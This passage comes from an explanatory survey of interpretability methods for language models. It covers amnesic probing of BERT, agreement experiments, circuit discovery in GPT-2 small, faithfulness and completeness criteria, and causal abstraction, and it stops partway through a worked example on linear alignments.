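| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
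|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.00 | 11.44 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.50 | 13.22 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.34 | 31.76 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Type of name | 93.53 | 86.09 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 59.25 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 58.51 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

A probe could identify where phrases start and end with about 85% accuracy, but removing that information from BERT's last layer did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing a property hurt prediction. Elazar and colleagues note that BERT may have used phrase boundaries before the last layer. In a further experiment on masked words, removing the boundaries from middle layers hurt prediction the most.

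The damage also varied by type of word. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words and removed the 12-label part-of-speech information, accuracy on conjunctions dropped from 78% to 4% and on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In one case the model predicted "rotate" in place of "and". The difference between word types makes sense if BERT uses part of speech to narrow down the candidates, because there are only a few determiners but thousands of nouns.

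Their results for individual layers bear on the claim that BERT processes language as a pipeline, starting with part of speech. For visible words, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11 of 12. For masked words, removing it did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read part of speech accurately only toward the last layers. The layer where a property is easiest to read is therefore a poor guide to where the model depends on it.

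The first row of the table is hardly a test, however, because removing 738 of 768 directions leaves almost nothing of the state, and removing as many random directions is nearly as destructive. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with gentler methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Mean projection computes the average state of the words with a given label, subtracts the average state of all other words, and removes only the resulting direction. For dependency labels it removes 41 directions, compared with 779 for the iterative method in the same study. Word-prediction accuracy was as follows, again starting from 94.12% for the intact model.

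| Property | Iterative removal | Random, same number | Mean projection | Random, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.74 | 4.67 | 79.49 | 93.98 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 14.60 | 4.86 | 65.39 | 93.85 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 72.95 | 90.21 | 86.87 | 94.05 |

In this rerun, iterative removal of dependency labels and fine part-of-speech labels did less damage than removing random directions, so those results are not evidence about whether the model uses these properties. Mean projection has a much smaller but still clear effect in all three cases. With this method, removing the fine part-of-speech labels lowers accuracy by 29 percentage points instead of 80, so most of the original drop came from removing other information. Mean projection still removed the property about as thoroughly, since new probes trained afterwards scored at most slightly above what always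 guessing the most common label would achieve. LEACE, a method with a mathematical guarantee that no linear probe can recover the property, gave similar results. These results still support the conclusion that BERT's last step depends on part of speech, but the effect is smaller than it appeared in 2020.

### Grammatical number in nouns and verbs

Predicting words draws on many kinds of information at once, so a drop in accuracy after a property is removed does not show how the model used that property. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, chose subject–verb agreement, a task that a model cannot solve without grammatical number. They masked the verb in Wikipedia sentences from the dataset of Linzen and colleagues and checked whether BERT gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

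Lasri and colleagues trained separate probes on nouns, visible verbs, masked verbs, and nouns and verbs together. The probes could decode grammatical number almost perfectly from nouns and visible verbs at every layer. At masked verbs, number was absent at the start, since the mask is the same for every verb, but it was almost fully decodable by the middle layers. The researchers then used the iterative method to remove number, testing each set of directions on both nouns and verbs.

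Removing the noun directions at the subject lowered agreement accuracy, but removing the verb directions there did not. At the masked verb, only removing the verb directions lowered accuracy. BERT thus stores grammatical number along different directions in nouns and verbs, and its agreement predictions depend on both. The mismatched removals also serve as a control, because they show that deleting directions does not by itself lower accuracy.

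The probe trained on nouns and verbs together is a counterpart, in a real model, of the toy probe that reads $b$. It recovered the grammatical number of both almost perfectly, but removing its directions at the masked verb had little effect on agreement. Someone who measured only the probe's accuracy could have concluded that BERT has one general representation of number and uses it for agreement.

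Lasri and colleagues also traced when the information moves. Removing number at the subject lowered accuracy only up to layer 8, and removing it at the verb lowered accuracy only from about layer 9, so the transfer was complete by about that layer. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject in one layer had almost no effect, while blocking it across several layers lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Blocking attention to the subject from every position lowered it by up to 40 points. Most of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words in the sentence. These results partly describe a procedure, but they don't identify the attention heads that carry it out.

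### Nested brackets

With English sentences, researchers can only guess which properties a model needs to track. With strings of brackets they know. In a string such as ([{}]), each closing bracket must match the most recently opened bracket that is still open. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on such strings and studied three quantities:

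- depth, the number of brackets open at each point, which for this string is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0;
- distance, the number of links between two brackets in the string's tree, as in Hewitt and Manning's structural probe;
- the top of the stack, the most recently opened bracket that is still open.

Only the top of the stack determines which type of bracket may close next.

The models had two layers with one attention head each, and states of 16, 32 or 64 numbers. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. Sharma and colleagues measured long-distance accuracy, the share of correct predictions for closing brackets whose opening bracket is at least 10 positions back. This accuracy was between 98.2% and 100%, and it was above 99.8% in four harder variants with up to 40 types and a depth of up to 18.

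All three quantities were decodable. In the harder variants, a linear probe for depth explained 71% to 89% of the variance. The evidence for distance was weaker, with a correlation of only 0.35 between predicted and true distances in the basic model. The top of the stack could be read from the attention weights. At a closing bracket, the head in the second layer put more than 98% of its attention on the matching opening bracket, compared with 1% to 2% if it attended equally to all positions.

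Sharma and colleagues then intervened on each quantity. For depth and distance, they removed the directions that the probes had found. For the top of the stack, they masked only one attention edge, which stopped the head from attending to the matching bracket. The table shows the change in long-distance accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures for depth and for masking come from the harder variants, and the others come from the basic model.

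| Intervention | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Remove the depth directions | 0 |
| Remove 2 distance directions | 0.000 |
| Remove 2 random directions | −0.197 |
| Remove 8 distance directions | −0.015 |
| Remove 8 random directions | −0.485 |
| Mask attention to a random position | −0.014 |
| Mask attention to the matching bracket | −0.967 |

Removing random directions hurt performance far more than removing the probe's directions, the opposite of what one expects from a control. This is probably because a random direction overlaps a little with everything in the state, including the bracket type needed for the output, whereas the distance directions hardly overlap with the bracket type.

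Masking was bound to do some damage, since only attention can bring the type of the opening bracket to the position where the model must close it. But the size of the drop shows that the model relies on a single direct path. In BERT, blocking the direct path from subject to verb lowered performance by only about 10 points, because most of the information traveled indirectly.

The results for depth don't rule out that a model uses depth. In the strings that Sharma and colleagues generated, depth determines when a string may end and when the maximum depth forces a bracket to close. Long-distance accuracy doesn't measure how well a model predicts either one, so removing the depth directions could leave that score unchanged even if the model uses depth for those predictions.

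Sharma and colleagues add a more important qualification in an appendix. An attention head determines where to attend by comparing a query vector from the position that reads with a key vector from each position it might read from. When they removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys of the second layer, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions removed and by 0.89 with 32. The directions that seemed unused in the residual stream therefore help compute the attention pattern that the model relies on. This fits badly with their summary that the model causally uses only the top of the stack.

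The conflict may be due to where the directions were removed. Sharma and colleagues trained the probes on states from the final layer, after both attention steps. If they also removed the directions there, as it appears, the removal could affect only how the state is converted into an output, not the attention pattern. The test on queries and keys also has a weakness, because they compared its effect with that of the earlier removals and not with that of removing random dimensions from queries and keys. The states have at most 64 numbers, so removing any 32 dimensions might do similar harm.

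To test whether the result extends to language, Sharma and colleagues trained the same architecture on English template sentences with one subject and up to three attractors. The model chose the right verb form in more than 99% of cases. Masking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, the model had spread this step over both layers, and accuracy fell to chance only when both were masked. The subject's grammatical number was therefore both decodable and used. Sharma and colleagues give the number of attractors as an example of a property that is decodable but unused, but a probe could not read it reliably from new kinds of sentences, and they report no removal test for it. All these models have two layers and solve tasks that depend on finding one earlier token, so larger models that combine several sources of information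 may behave differently.

### Probe scores and grammar tests in 32 models

Agarwal and colleagues used a regression to test whether models with better syntax probe scores also do better on tests of grammar. They trained three kinds of syntax probe, including the structural probe, on each of 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair, using BLiMP, a benchmark that covers 13 areas of English grammar.

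The probes' scores barely predicted overall accuracy, if at all. The structural probe's scores explained about 5% of the variation, which was not statistically significant, and the scores of a probe that predicts each word's head explained none. For subject–verb agreement, where one would most expect a connection, the slope was slightly negative and not significant. Two of the probes did predict accuracy on pronouns such as "himself" that must match an earlier noun. But Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe on similarity of meaning between words, which involves no syntax, and its scores predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, so an isolated correlation of this kind may be an accident.

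This is good evidence against using syntax probes to rank models by their command of grammar, but weak evidence against the idea that each model uses the syntax in its states, because a correlation across models does not test what happens within one. For example, suppose two models both compute $s = 2a$, but $b$ is noisy in one and exact in the other. A probe that relies on $b$ will score them differently, although they predict every verb equally well. Conversely, better training could raise both probe scores and grammar scores, producing a strong correlation even if no model used the directions that the probe reads. The models also had similar accuracies on the grammar tests, which left little variation for any probe to explain.

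Agarwal and colleagues ran two checks within individual models. For four difficult sets of sentence pairs, they tested whether the probe recovered the relevant link, such as the one between subject and verb, in the same sentences where the model preferred the grammatical version. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched in only 40% to 60% of sentences for most models. If the probe finds the link in half of the sentences, the outcomes would match about half of the time even if they were unrelated.

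They also compared the probe's scores on whole trees between pairs that a model got right and pairs that it got wrong. The scores were reliably higher for the pairs the model got right in at least five models on only 8 of the benchmark's 67 test sets. These checks come closer to testing whether models use the encoded property, but they are still observational. Agarwal and colleagues state that they ran no interventions and that a model may represent the link in a form their probes cannot read.

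### Where removal tests go wrong

A removal test can fail by deleting too much or too little. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both failures for several methods, using subject–verb agreement in BERT. They trained separate validation probes, one for the number of the subject and one for the number of an attractor next to the verb, and applied them to the states after each intervention. An intervention on the subject's number is complete if the first probe now gives the intended answer, and selective if the second probe's answer has not changed. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different measure.)

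Suppose an intervention is meant to turn a singular subject into a plural one, and the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9. Completeness is 0.9. If the probability that the attractor is plural has meanwhile moved from 0.8 to 0.6, the change is 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores into one, reliability, using the harmonic mean:

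$$R = \frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.75}{0.9 + 0.75} \approx 0.82$$

The harmonic mean is low whenever either score is low, so an intervention that changes nothing cannot score well merely by being selective.

No method was reliable at every layer, and more complete interventions tended to be less selective. Methods that remove a property were far less reliable than methods that replace its value with another, as when we reversed $a$ in the toy model. The more reliable interventions also had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb, which supports this measure of reliability. But the measure depends on validation probes, and an intervention might change their predictions by changing a copy of the property that the model never uses.

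The model may also recover what an intervention removes. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information about visible words from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Their iterative method deletes only what a linear probe can find, so information in another format survives, and later layers can convert it back to a linear one.

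Redundant copies of a property are a harder problem, because a model can use the property heavily and still perform normally after a test removes some of the copies. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) looked for such copies with a probe that ignores a random part of its input at each training step, which prevents it from settling on one copy. The paper found that models store syntactic information redundantly. Interventions guided by these probes showed that question-answering models used syntax, which interventions guided by ordinary probes had missed.

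Similar compensation occurs when researchers remove parts of the network. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) studied how a language model recalls facts and found that later layers made up for part of the damage when researchers disabled an earlier one. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to individual attention heads and ordinary text. The repair was common in later layers of several models, but imperfect and uneven. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews this work and describes one remedy, in which researchers first remove the main components and then look for others whose removal does more damage than before. In the toy model with the score $2a + b$, removing $b$ alone leaves "are" in place, but removing it after $a$ reduces the score from 1 to 0.

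Researchers can also test whether a model uses a property without removing it, by measuring how sensitive the model's error is to small changes in its states. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, did this for 12 properties, including part of speech and dependency labels. They used two models from the Pythia family, whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. After the first few dozen training steps, the error in predicting the next word was usually more sensitive along the directions that encoded a property than along those of a control probe trained on random labels. So the directions that linguistic probes find mostly do affect the model's predictions. But Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found a different pattern in Pythia models of six sizes on four kinds of non-grammatical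 task. From training step 1,000 onward, a probe could read the relevant variable almost perfectly, yet pushing the states along the probe's direction had no detectable effect on the answer in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training stage. Xun tested only one kind of push, at one place in the network, so other interventions might have had more effect.

An example from outside grammar shows that neither sensitivity nor alignment with a probe is enough on its own. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped the model's "True" or "False" answer for 18% of statements, so the model does use it. They then split the model's internal states into 16,384 learned features and removed 16 at a time. Removing the features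 most aligned with the probe flipped 6% of answers, and removing those to which the output was most sensitive flipped 5%. Removing features that ranked high on both measures flipped 12%, while removing random features flipped about 1%. The study covers one layer of one model, but it gives a reason to test each part of a probe's direction separately, even when the direction as a whole matters.

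## What it means to say that a model implements an algorithm

When Lasri and colleagues removed the subject's grammatical number from BERT's states, BERT became worse at choosing between "is" and "are", so BERT uses that information. To explain how BERT gets from the subject's number to the verb, a researcher has to propose an algorithm. A claim that a model runs a certain algorithm involves four distinct things.

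A behavior is a regular pattern in the model's outputs, such as a higher probability for "are" than for "is" after plural subjects. In practice, a dataset and a score define the behavior. An algorithm is an ordered procedure over named variables that would produce the behavior. In this example, it could find the subject, store its number in a variable $n$, and output the verb form that matches $n$. Anyone can write down such an algorithm without looking inside a model. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that produces the behavior. It may be just a list of attention heads, with no account of what they compute. Claiming that the circuit runs the algorithm means specifying which internal state holds $n$ and asserting that the rest of the network responds to that state as the algorithm responds to $n$.

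### Three rules for agreement

Any of three simple rules would make a model prefer "are" after "The keys". The model could copy the number of the first noun, of the nearest noun before the verb, or of the subject. The table shows the verb form that each rule gives for four sentence beginnings.

| Beginning | First noun | Nearest noun | Subject (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys | are | are | are |
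| The keys to the cabinet | are | is | are |
| Near the cabinets the key | are | is | is |
| Near the cabinets the key to the doors | are | are | is |

All three rules give the same verb after "The keys", so that example can't show which rule a model follows. After "The keys to the cabinet", the nearest-noun rule gives a different verb from the other two, and after "Near the cabinets the key", the first-noun rule does. No single sentence can separate all three rules, because there are only two verb forms, but these two examples together can. In the longest example, only the subject rule gives the right verb.

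Many test templates always put the subject first. For example, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates number agreement with "The key next to the counter" and its plural. On such data the first-noun rule and the subject rule always give the same answer, so a perfect score rules out only the nearest-noun rule. Looking inside the model on this data doesn't distinguish the two rules either, because any state that holds the first noun's number also holds the subject's.

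Better test sentences can rule out only the rules that somebody has thought of. The rule "Copy the number of the first noun outside a prepositional phrase" gives the right verb in all four rows of the table but fails on "The man's keys". Some algorithms always produce the same output by different steps, so no sentence can tell them apart, and researchers have to examine the steps.

### Marr's levels of analysis

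The behavior, the algorithm and the circuit correspond roughly to David Marr's three levels of description. The computational level describes what the system computes and why. In our example, the system computes a verb form from the beginning of a sentence. The level of representation and algorithm describes the format in which the system holds information and the steps that transform it. The implementation level describes the physical device or, for a language model, the weights and components. Marr's middle level covers representation and algorithm together because a procedure works only on information in a certain format. For example, adding column by column and carrying the one works for 27 + 64 but not for XXVII + LXIV. A probing result about "keys" and an algorithm for agreement are therefore parts of one description at the middle level, while a list of attention heads alone belongs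 to the implementation level.

These levels can be divided further. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a method for training neural networks. Adam is a more specific version of it, and Adam with a fixed learning rate is more specific still. Similarly, one model can implement both "copy the subject's number" and a longer procedure that also specifies how to find the subject. Two algorithms conflict only if they require different intermediate values.

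### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The standard example of a circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which tested the 12-layer GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items. They then measured the logit difference. A logit is the model's score for a word before scores are converted to probabilities, and the difference is the indirect object's logit minus that of the subject ("John"). It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model gave the indirect object the higher score in 99.3% of them.

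Wang and colleagues proposed an algorithm that collects the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), discards any name that occurs more than once, and outputs the remaining name.

To find the circuit they worked backward from the output with an intervention called path patching. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced what one head sends along certain connections with what it sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, that connection mattered. Having found the heads that affect the output directly, they looked for the heads that affect those, and so on. In the order in which the model computes, the circuit works like this:

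1. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. *Induction heads* produce the same signal with the help of *previous token heads*, through the two-step mechanism that Elhage and colleagues had found.
2. At the final "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and pass the signal on to the name mover heads.
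3. *Name mover heads*, also at the final "to", attend to earlier names and copy them to the output. The signal lowers their attention to "John", so they attend mainly to "Mary".

The circuit also contains *negative name movers*, which lower the score of the names they attend to, and *backup name movers*, which copy the indirect object only after the regular name movers are ablated. Because of these backups, ablating all the regular name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%. In total, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

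Wang and colleagues also tested what the heads compute. To check that the name movers copy names, they calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. To find out what the signal from the second "John" contains, they replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences in which the signal pointed to a different position. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% of the amount that patching the S-inhibition heads did. When the outputs came from sentences with different names in the same positions, the effect was below 8%. So these heads mostly transmit the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself, a detail that the three-line algorithm leaves out.

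The account has a large gap because it doesn't explain the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left in place. When they did ablate every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

### Faithfulness and completeness

To measure how much of the behavior a circuit $C$ carries, Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside it. They replaced each outside head's output with its average over sentences from the same template that contain three unrelated names. The averages keep the grammar of the sentence but lose the information about which name occurs twice. With $F(C)$ for the average logit difference that remains and $M$ for the full model, faithfulness is the gap

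$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46$$

That is 13% of 3.56, so the circuit retains 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and either one alone gives a logit difference of 3.5. Then $C_1$ is perfectly faithful, and nothing in its score points to $C_2$. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness criterion. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, removing $K$ should do the same to the circuit as to the full model, so the following number should be small:

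$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

In the example, let $K = C_1$. The circuit then has nothing left and scores 0, while the full model still scores 3.5 by the other route, so the gap is 3.5.

Wang and colleagues found only a small gap between the indirect-object circuit and the full model when they removed random subsets of heads or a whole class of heads. When they searched for the worst subsets by adding one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire score of 3.56, so the circuit is incomplete. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. Judged by faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would be preferable, even though it leaves out known parts.

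Neither criterion tests whether the heads follow the proposed algorithm. That requires inputs on which different algorithms give different answers, as with the three agreement rules. In all the original sentences, "output the name that occurs once" and "output the name that is not the giver" give the same answer. Wang and colleagues separated them by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives anything, so that both names occur twice. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John did not reduce performance, so the length of the passage was not the cause. The result fits neither rule exactly. The extra "Mary" would not affect a model that avoided the giver, and a model that only discarded repeated names would not favor either one. GPT-2 small relies on repetition, but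 something else still favors "Mary", and Wang and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't cover how the circuit behaves on these inputs.

### Causal abstraction

Wang and colleagues devised a new experiment for each class of heads. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed a general test in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. The researcher writes the algorithm as a causal model, a set of variables with a function that computes each one from others. The researcher then aligns each variable with a place in the network and uses interchange interventions to test whether the states at those places behave like the variables.

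Their example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first computes $S_1 = x + y$ at some location $L$ and then adds $z$. On the input (1, 2, 3) the answer is 6. We now run the network on (4, 5, 6), save the state at $L$, and run it on (1, 2, 3) again with the saved state in place of the original one. If $L$ holds $x + y$, the network should now output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In general, for a base input $a$ and a source input $a'$, the test is whether

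$$C^{S_1 \leftarrow a'}(a) = N^{L \leftarrow a'}(a)$$

The left side is the algorithm's output on $a$ when $S_1$ is set to its value on $a'$. The right side is the network's output on $a$ when the state at $L$ is replaced with the one from the run on $a'$. If the two are equal for all pairs of inputs, and the same is true of the other variables, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The algorithm leaves out most of the network's detail but correctly predicts the effect of every such swap.

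The choice of inputs matters here too. The table shows what the network would output on (1, 2, 3) if the state at $L$ were different.

| What $L$ holds | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 12 | 13 |
| $x + z$ | 12 | 15 |
| $y + z$ | 12 | 16 |
| $x$ alone | 9 | 9 |

With the source (4, 5, 6), a result of 12 shows that $L$ holds the sum of two of the numbers but not which two. Only the other source separates all four hypotheses. For agreement, the base "Near the cabinets the key" and the source "Near the cabinets the keys" are a useful pair. The subject is singular in the base and plural in the source, but the first noun is plural in both, so copying the state that holds the subject's number from the source into the base should change "is" to "are". Two sentences that both begin with the subject can't separate the two rules this way, because the subject is also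 the first noun.

Real networks rarely match an algorithm on every pair of inputs, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the algorithm abstracts the network exactly at 100% and approximately below that.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to BERT, which they had trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences combined words such as "every", "some" and "no" with negation and adjectives, and a logical procedure generated the right answers. BERT was right in 88% of cases and a recurrent network in 46%. One step of the procedure determines how the two object phrases are related, for instance that every "angry baker" is a "baker". Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 sentence pairs that the model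 answered correctly and looked for the largest subset in which every swap had the result the procedure predicts. For most steps of the procedure, this subset was substantial in BERT and much smaller in the recurrent network. They call this a partial success, since outside the subset BERT's behavior under the swaps doesn't fit the procedure.

Geiger and colleagues connect the two questions by comparing their interventions with probes. Probes could read the relation between the object phrases from nearly every location examined. The interventions succeeded at only a few locations, and worked best in the fourth layer, at the adjective of one of the phrases. This difference remained after they subtracted a control probe's accuracy, as Hewitt and Liang recommend.

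This early version of the method swaps whole vectors, but a variable may lie along a direction that many neurons share, as in the structural probe. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extended the method to such cases with distributed alignment search. This procedure learns a rotation of the state vector, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two inputs and rotates the result back. It adjusts the rotation to make the model's outputs agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. This makes the test more useful, but it also means that the researcher searches for the alignment that most favors the hypothesis.

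### One dataset, several mechanisms

A circuit explains a model's behavior on some dataset, and the usual way of finding one assumes that the model handles the whole dataset alike. Current automated methods score how much each connection in the network matters for each example, average the scores over all examples and keep the connections with the highest averages. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when the assumption is false. They used a normalized version of faithfulness,

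$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $G$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1, and one that does no better than the ablated model scores 0.

Researchers mixed equal numbers of examples from two unrelated tasks, additions such as "10 + 50 =" and questions about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. The single circuit found for the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Nearly all of its connections belonged to one or both of the separate circuits. A researcher who saw only its high scores could look for a single algorithm behind it when none exists.

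A circuit found on one version of a task may not carry over to another version. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks, for example by changing the number of people in the indirect-object sentences or the syntax from active to passive. In three models, they found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. They counted a circuit as carrying over if it was about as faithful on the other variant as that variant's own circuit.

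| Outcome | Pairs of variants |
|---|---|
| Both circuits carry over | 43 |
| Only one carries over | 86 |
| Neither carries over | 7 |

In one model, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

Only 43 of the 136 pairs had circuits that carried over both ways, so a circuit from one kind of sentence often does not explain the model on a closely related kind. The other 93 pairs may not all involve different algorithms. When only one circuit carries over, the mechanism for the harder variant may include the mechanism for the easier one. The clearest evidence of different algorithms comes from the seven pairs in which neither circuit carried over. Even there, Rai and colleagues accounted for chance variation in the test sentences, but not in which circuit the search returns.

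To address this, they group the examples by which connections matter for each, then find one circuit per group. This separated the variants in all seven of the clearest cases, but it did not consistently outperform random grouping on the other pairs. For agreement, the result is a reason to look for circuits separately on "The keys to the cabinet" and "Near the cabinets the key" before treating them as one behavior.

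### Several circuits and algorithms for one behavior

Even on uniform data, a search for circuits may have many right answers. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that do the indirect-object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first result. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of their combined total. Each preferred the right name in every case when everything outside it was set to zero. On BLiMP, a benchmark of English minimal pairs, two circuits that scored 96.8% and 92.6% overlapped by 5.1%. For the indirect-object task, 20 such searches gave 20 accurate circuits with only 11 connections in common.

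Other search methods were also unstable. One returned different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the sentences, which should not affect the mechanism.

They also found a tiny circuit of three connections that gets 86.7% of the sentences right. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer to attention head 7 in layer 10, and from there to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, which normally lowers the score of the right answer. In isolation, with nothing to guide it, the head probably spreads its attention over all the words and lowers the score of every name in the sentence. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the score of "John" falls further. If this explanation is right, the three connections solve the task by a shortcut that contributes little to the model's normal computation.

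Part of the non-uniqueness therefore comes from a lenient criterion. A circuit counted as accurate if it ranked one name above the other, and there are many ways to do that. Another result from Chen and colleagues supports this. When a search method only had to get the right name, circuits from different random starting points overlapped by as little as 6%. When it had to reproduce the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 34%, which is still far from a unique circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that circuits remain meaningful and causally relevant, but that researchers should describe any circuit they find as one of many realizations of the behavior.

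Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked the same question of algorithms, using networks small enough to check every possibility. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", among other ways. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network perfectly, each with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as combinations of logic gates. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched. Both algorithms passed every interchange intervention, through a total of 159 alignments. So causal abstraction does not guarantee a single answer either.

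The implications for language models are unclear. In these experiments, the number of valid explanations rose steeply with network size, but it fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, up to four, and a language model has to learn many things at once. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toy models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

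Méloux and colleagues also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and control the model, even if other explanations do too. This is reasonable if the goal is to edit a model's behavior. It is less helpful for deciding whether a model finds the subject or takes the first noun, since the two rules make different predictions about new sentences and at most one can be right. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle the question, because many explanations in the XOR experiments were equally simple. They see more promise in stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and justify whatever it leaves out.

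### When the alignment does the work

Long before there were language models, philosophers asked what it takes for a physical system to run a program. An early view was that the system's states must map onto the program's states so that the transitions correspond. Geiger, Harding and Icard recount that "triviality arguments" persuaded many that this condition was too weak, because with enough freedom in the mapping, almost any system would count as running almost any program.

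*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for causal abstraction. If the alignment between a network's states and an algorithm's variables can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different states and that some state leads to each possible output. The alignment can then run the algorithm itself by working out the input from the state, looking up the value of the algorithm's variable for that input, and, after that value is swapped, returning a state that leads to the required output.

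They showed that this can happen in practice. For the indirect-object task, they used an algorithm with one variable, the order in which the names occur, and a small neural network as the alignment. With this setup, they got 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Powerful probes raise a similar worry, because they can learn a task by themselves.

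One reply is to allow only linear alignments, as most studies do. In the same experiments, linear alignments came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training, as we would want from a meaningful test. But this assumes that models store variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they don't always. A better reply is to test the alignment on new inputs. When the training and test sentences contained different names, the neural-network alignment failed. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that generalization and prediction are the best way to approach these questions. For agreement, one could learn an alignment on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet" and test it on "Near the cabinets the key".

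Linear alignments have a problem of their own, however, which is the subject of *Parasite Features*. Suppose a state consists of two numbers $(g, n)$. The number $g$ is −2 after "man" and 2 after "woman", and later layers ignore it. The number $n$ is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, and the model outputs "are" if $n$ is positive. "The man next to the counter" gives (−2, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1), so both continue with "is". Now choose the linear alignment $u = g + n$, $v = g - n$:

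| State | $g$ | $n$ | $u$ | $v$ | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | is |
| Woman | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | is |
| Man, with $u$ from woman | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | are |

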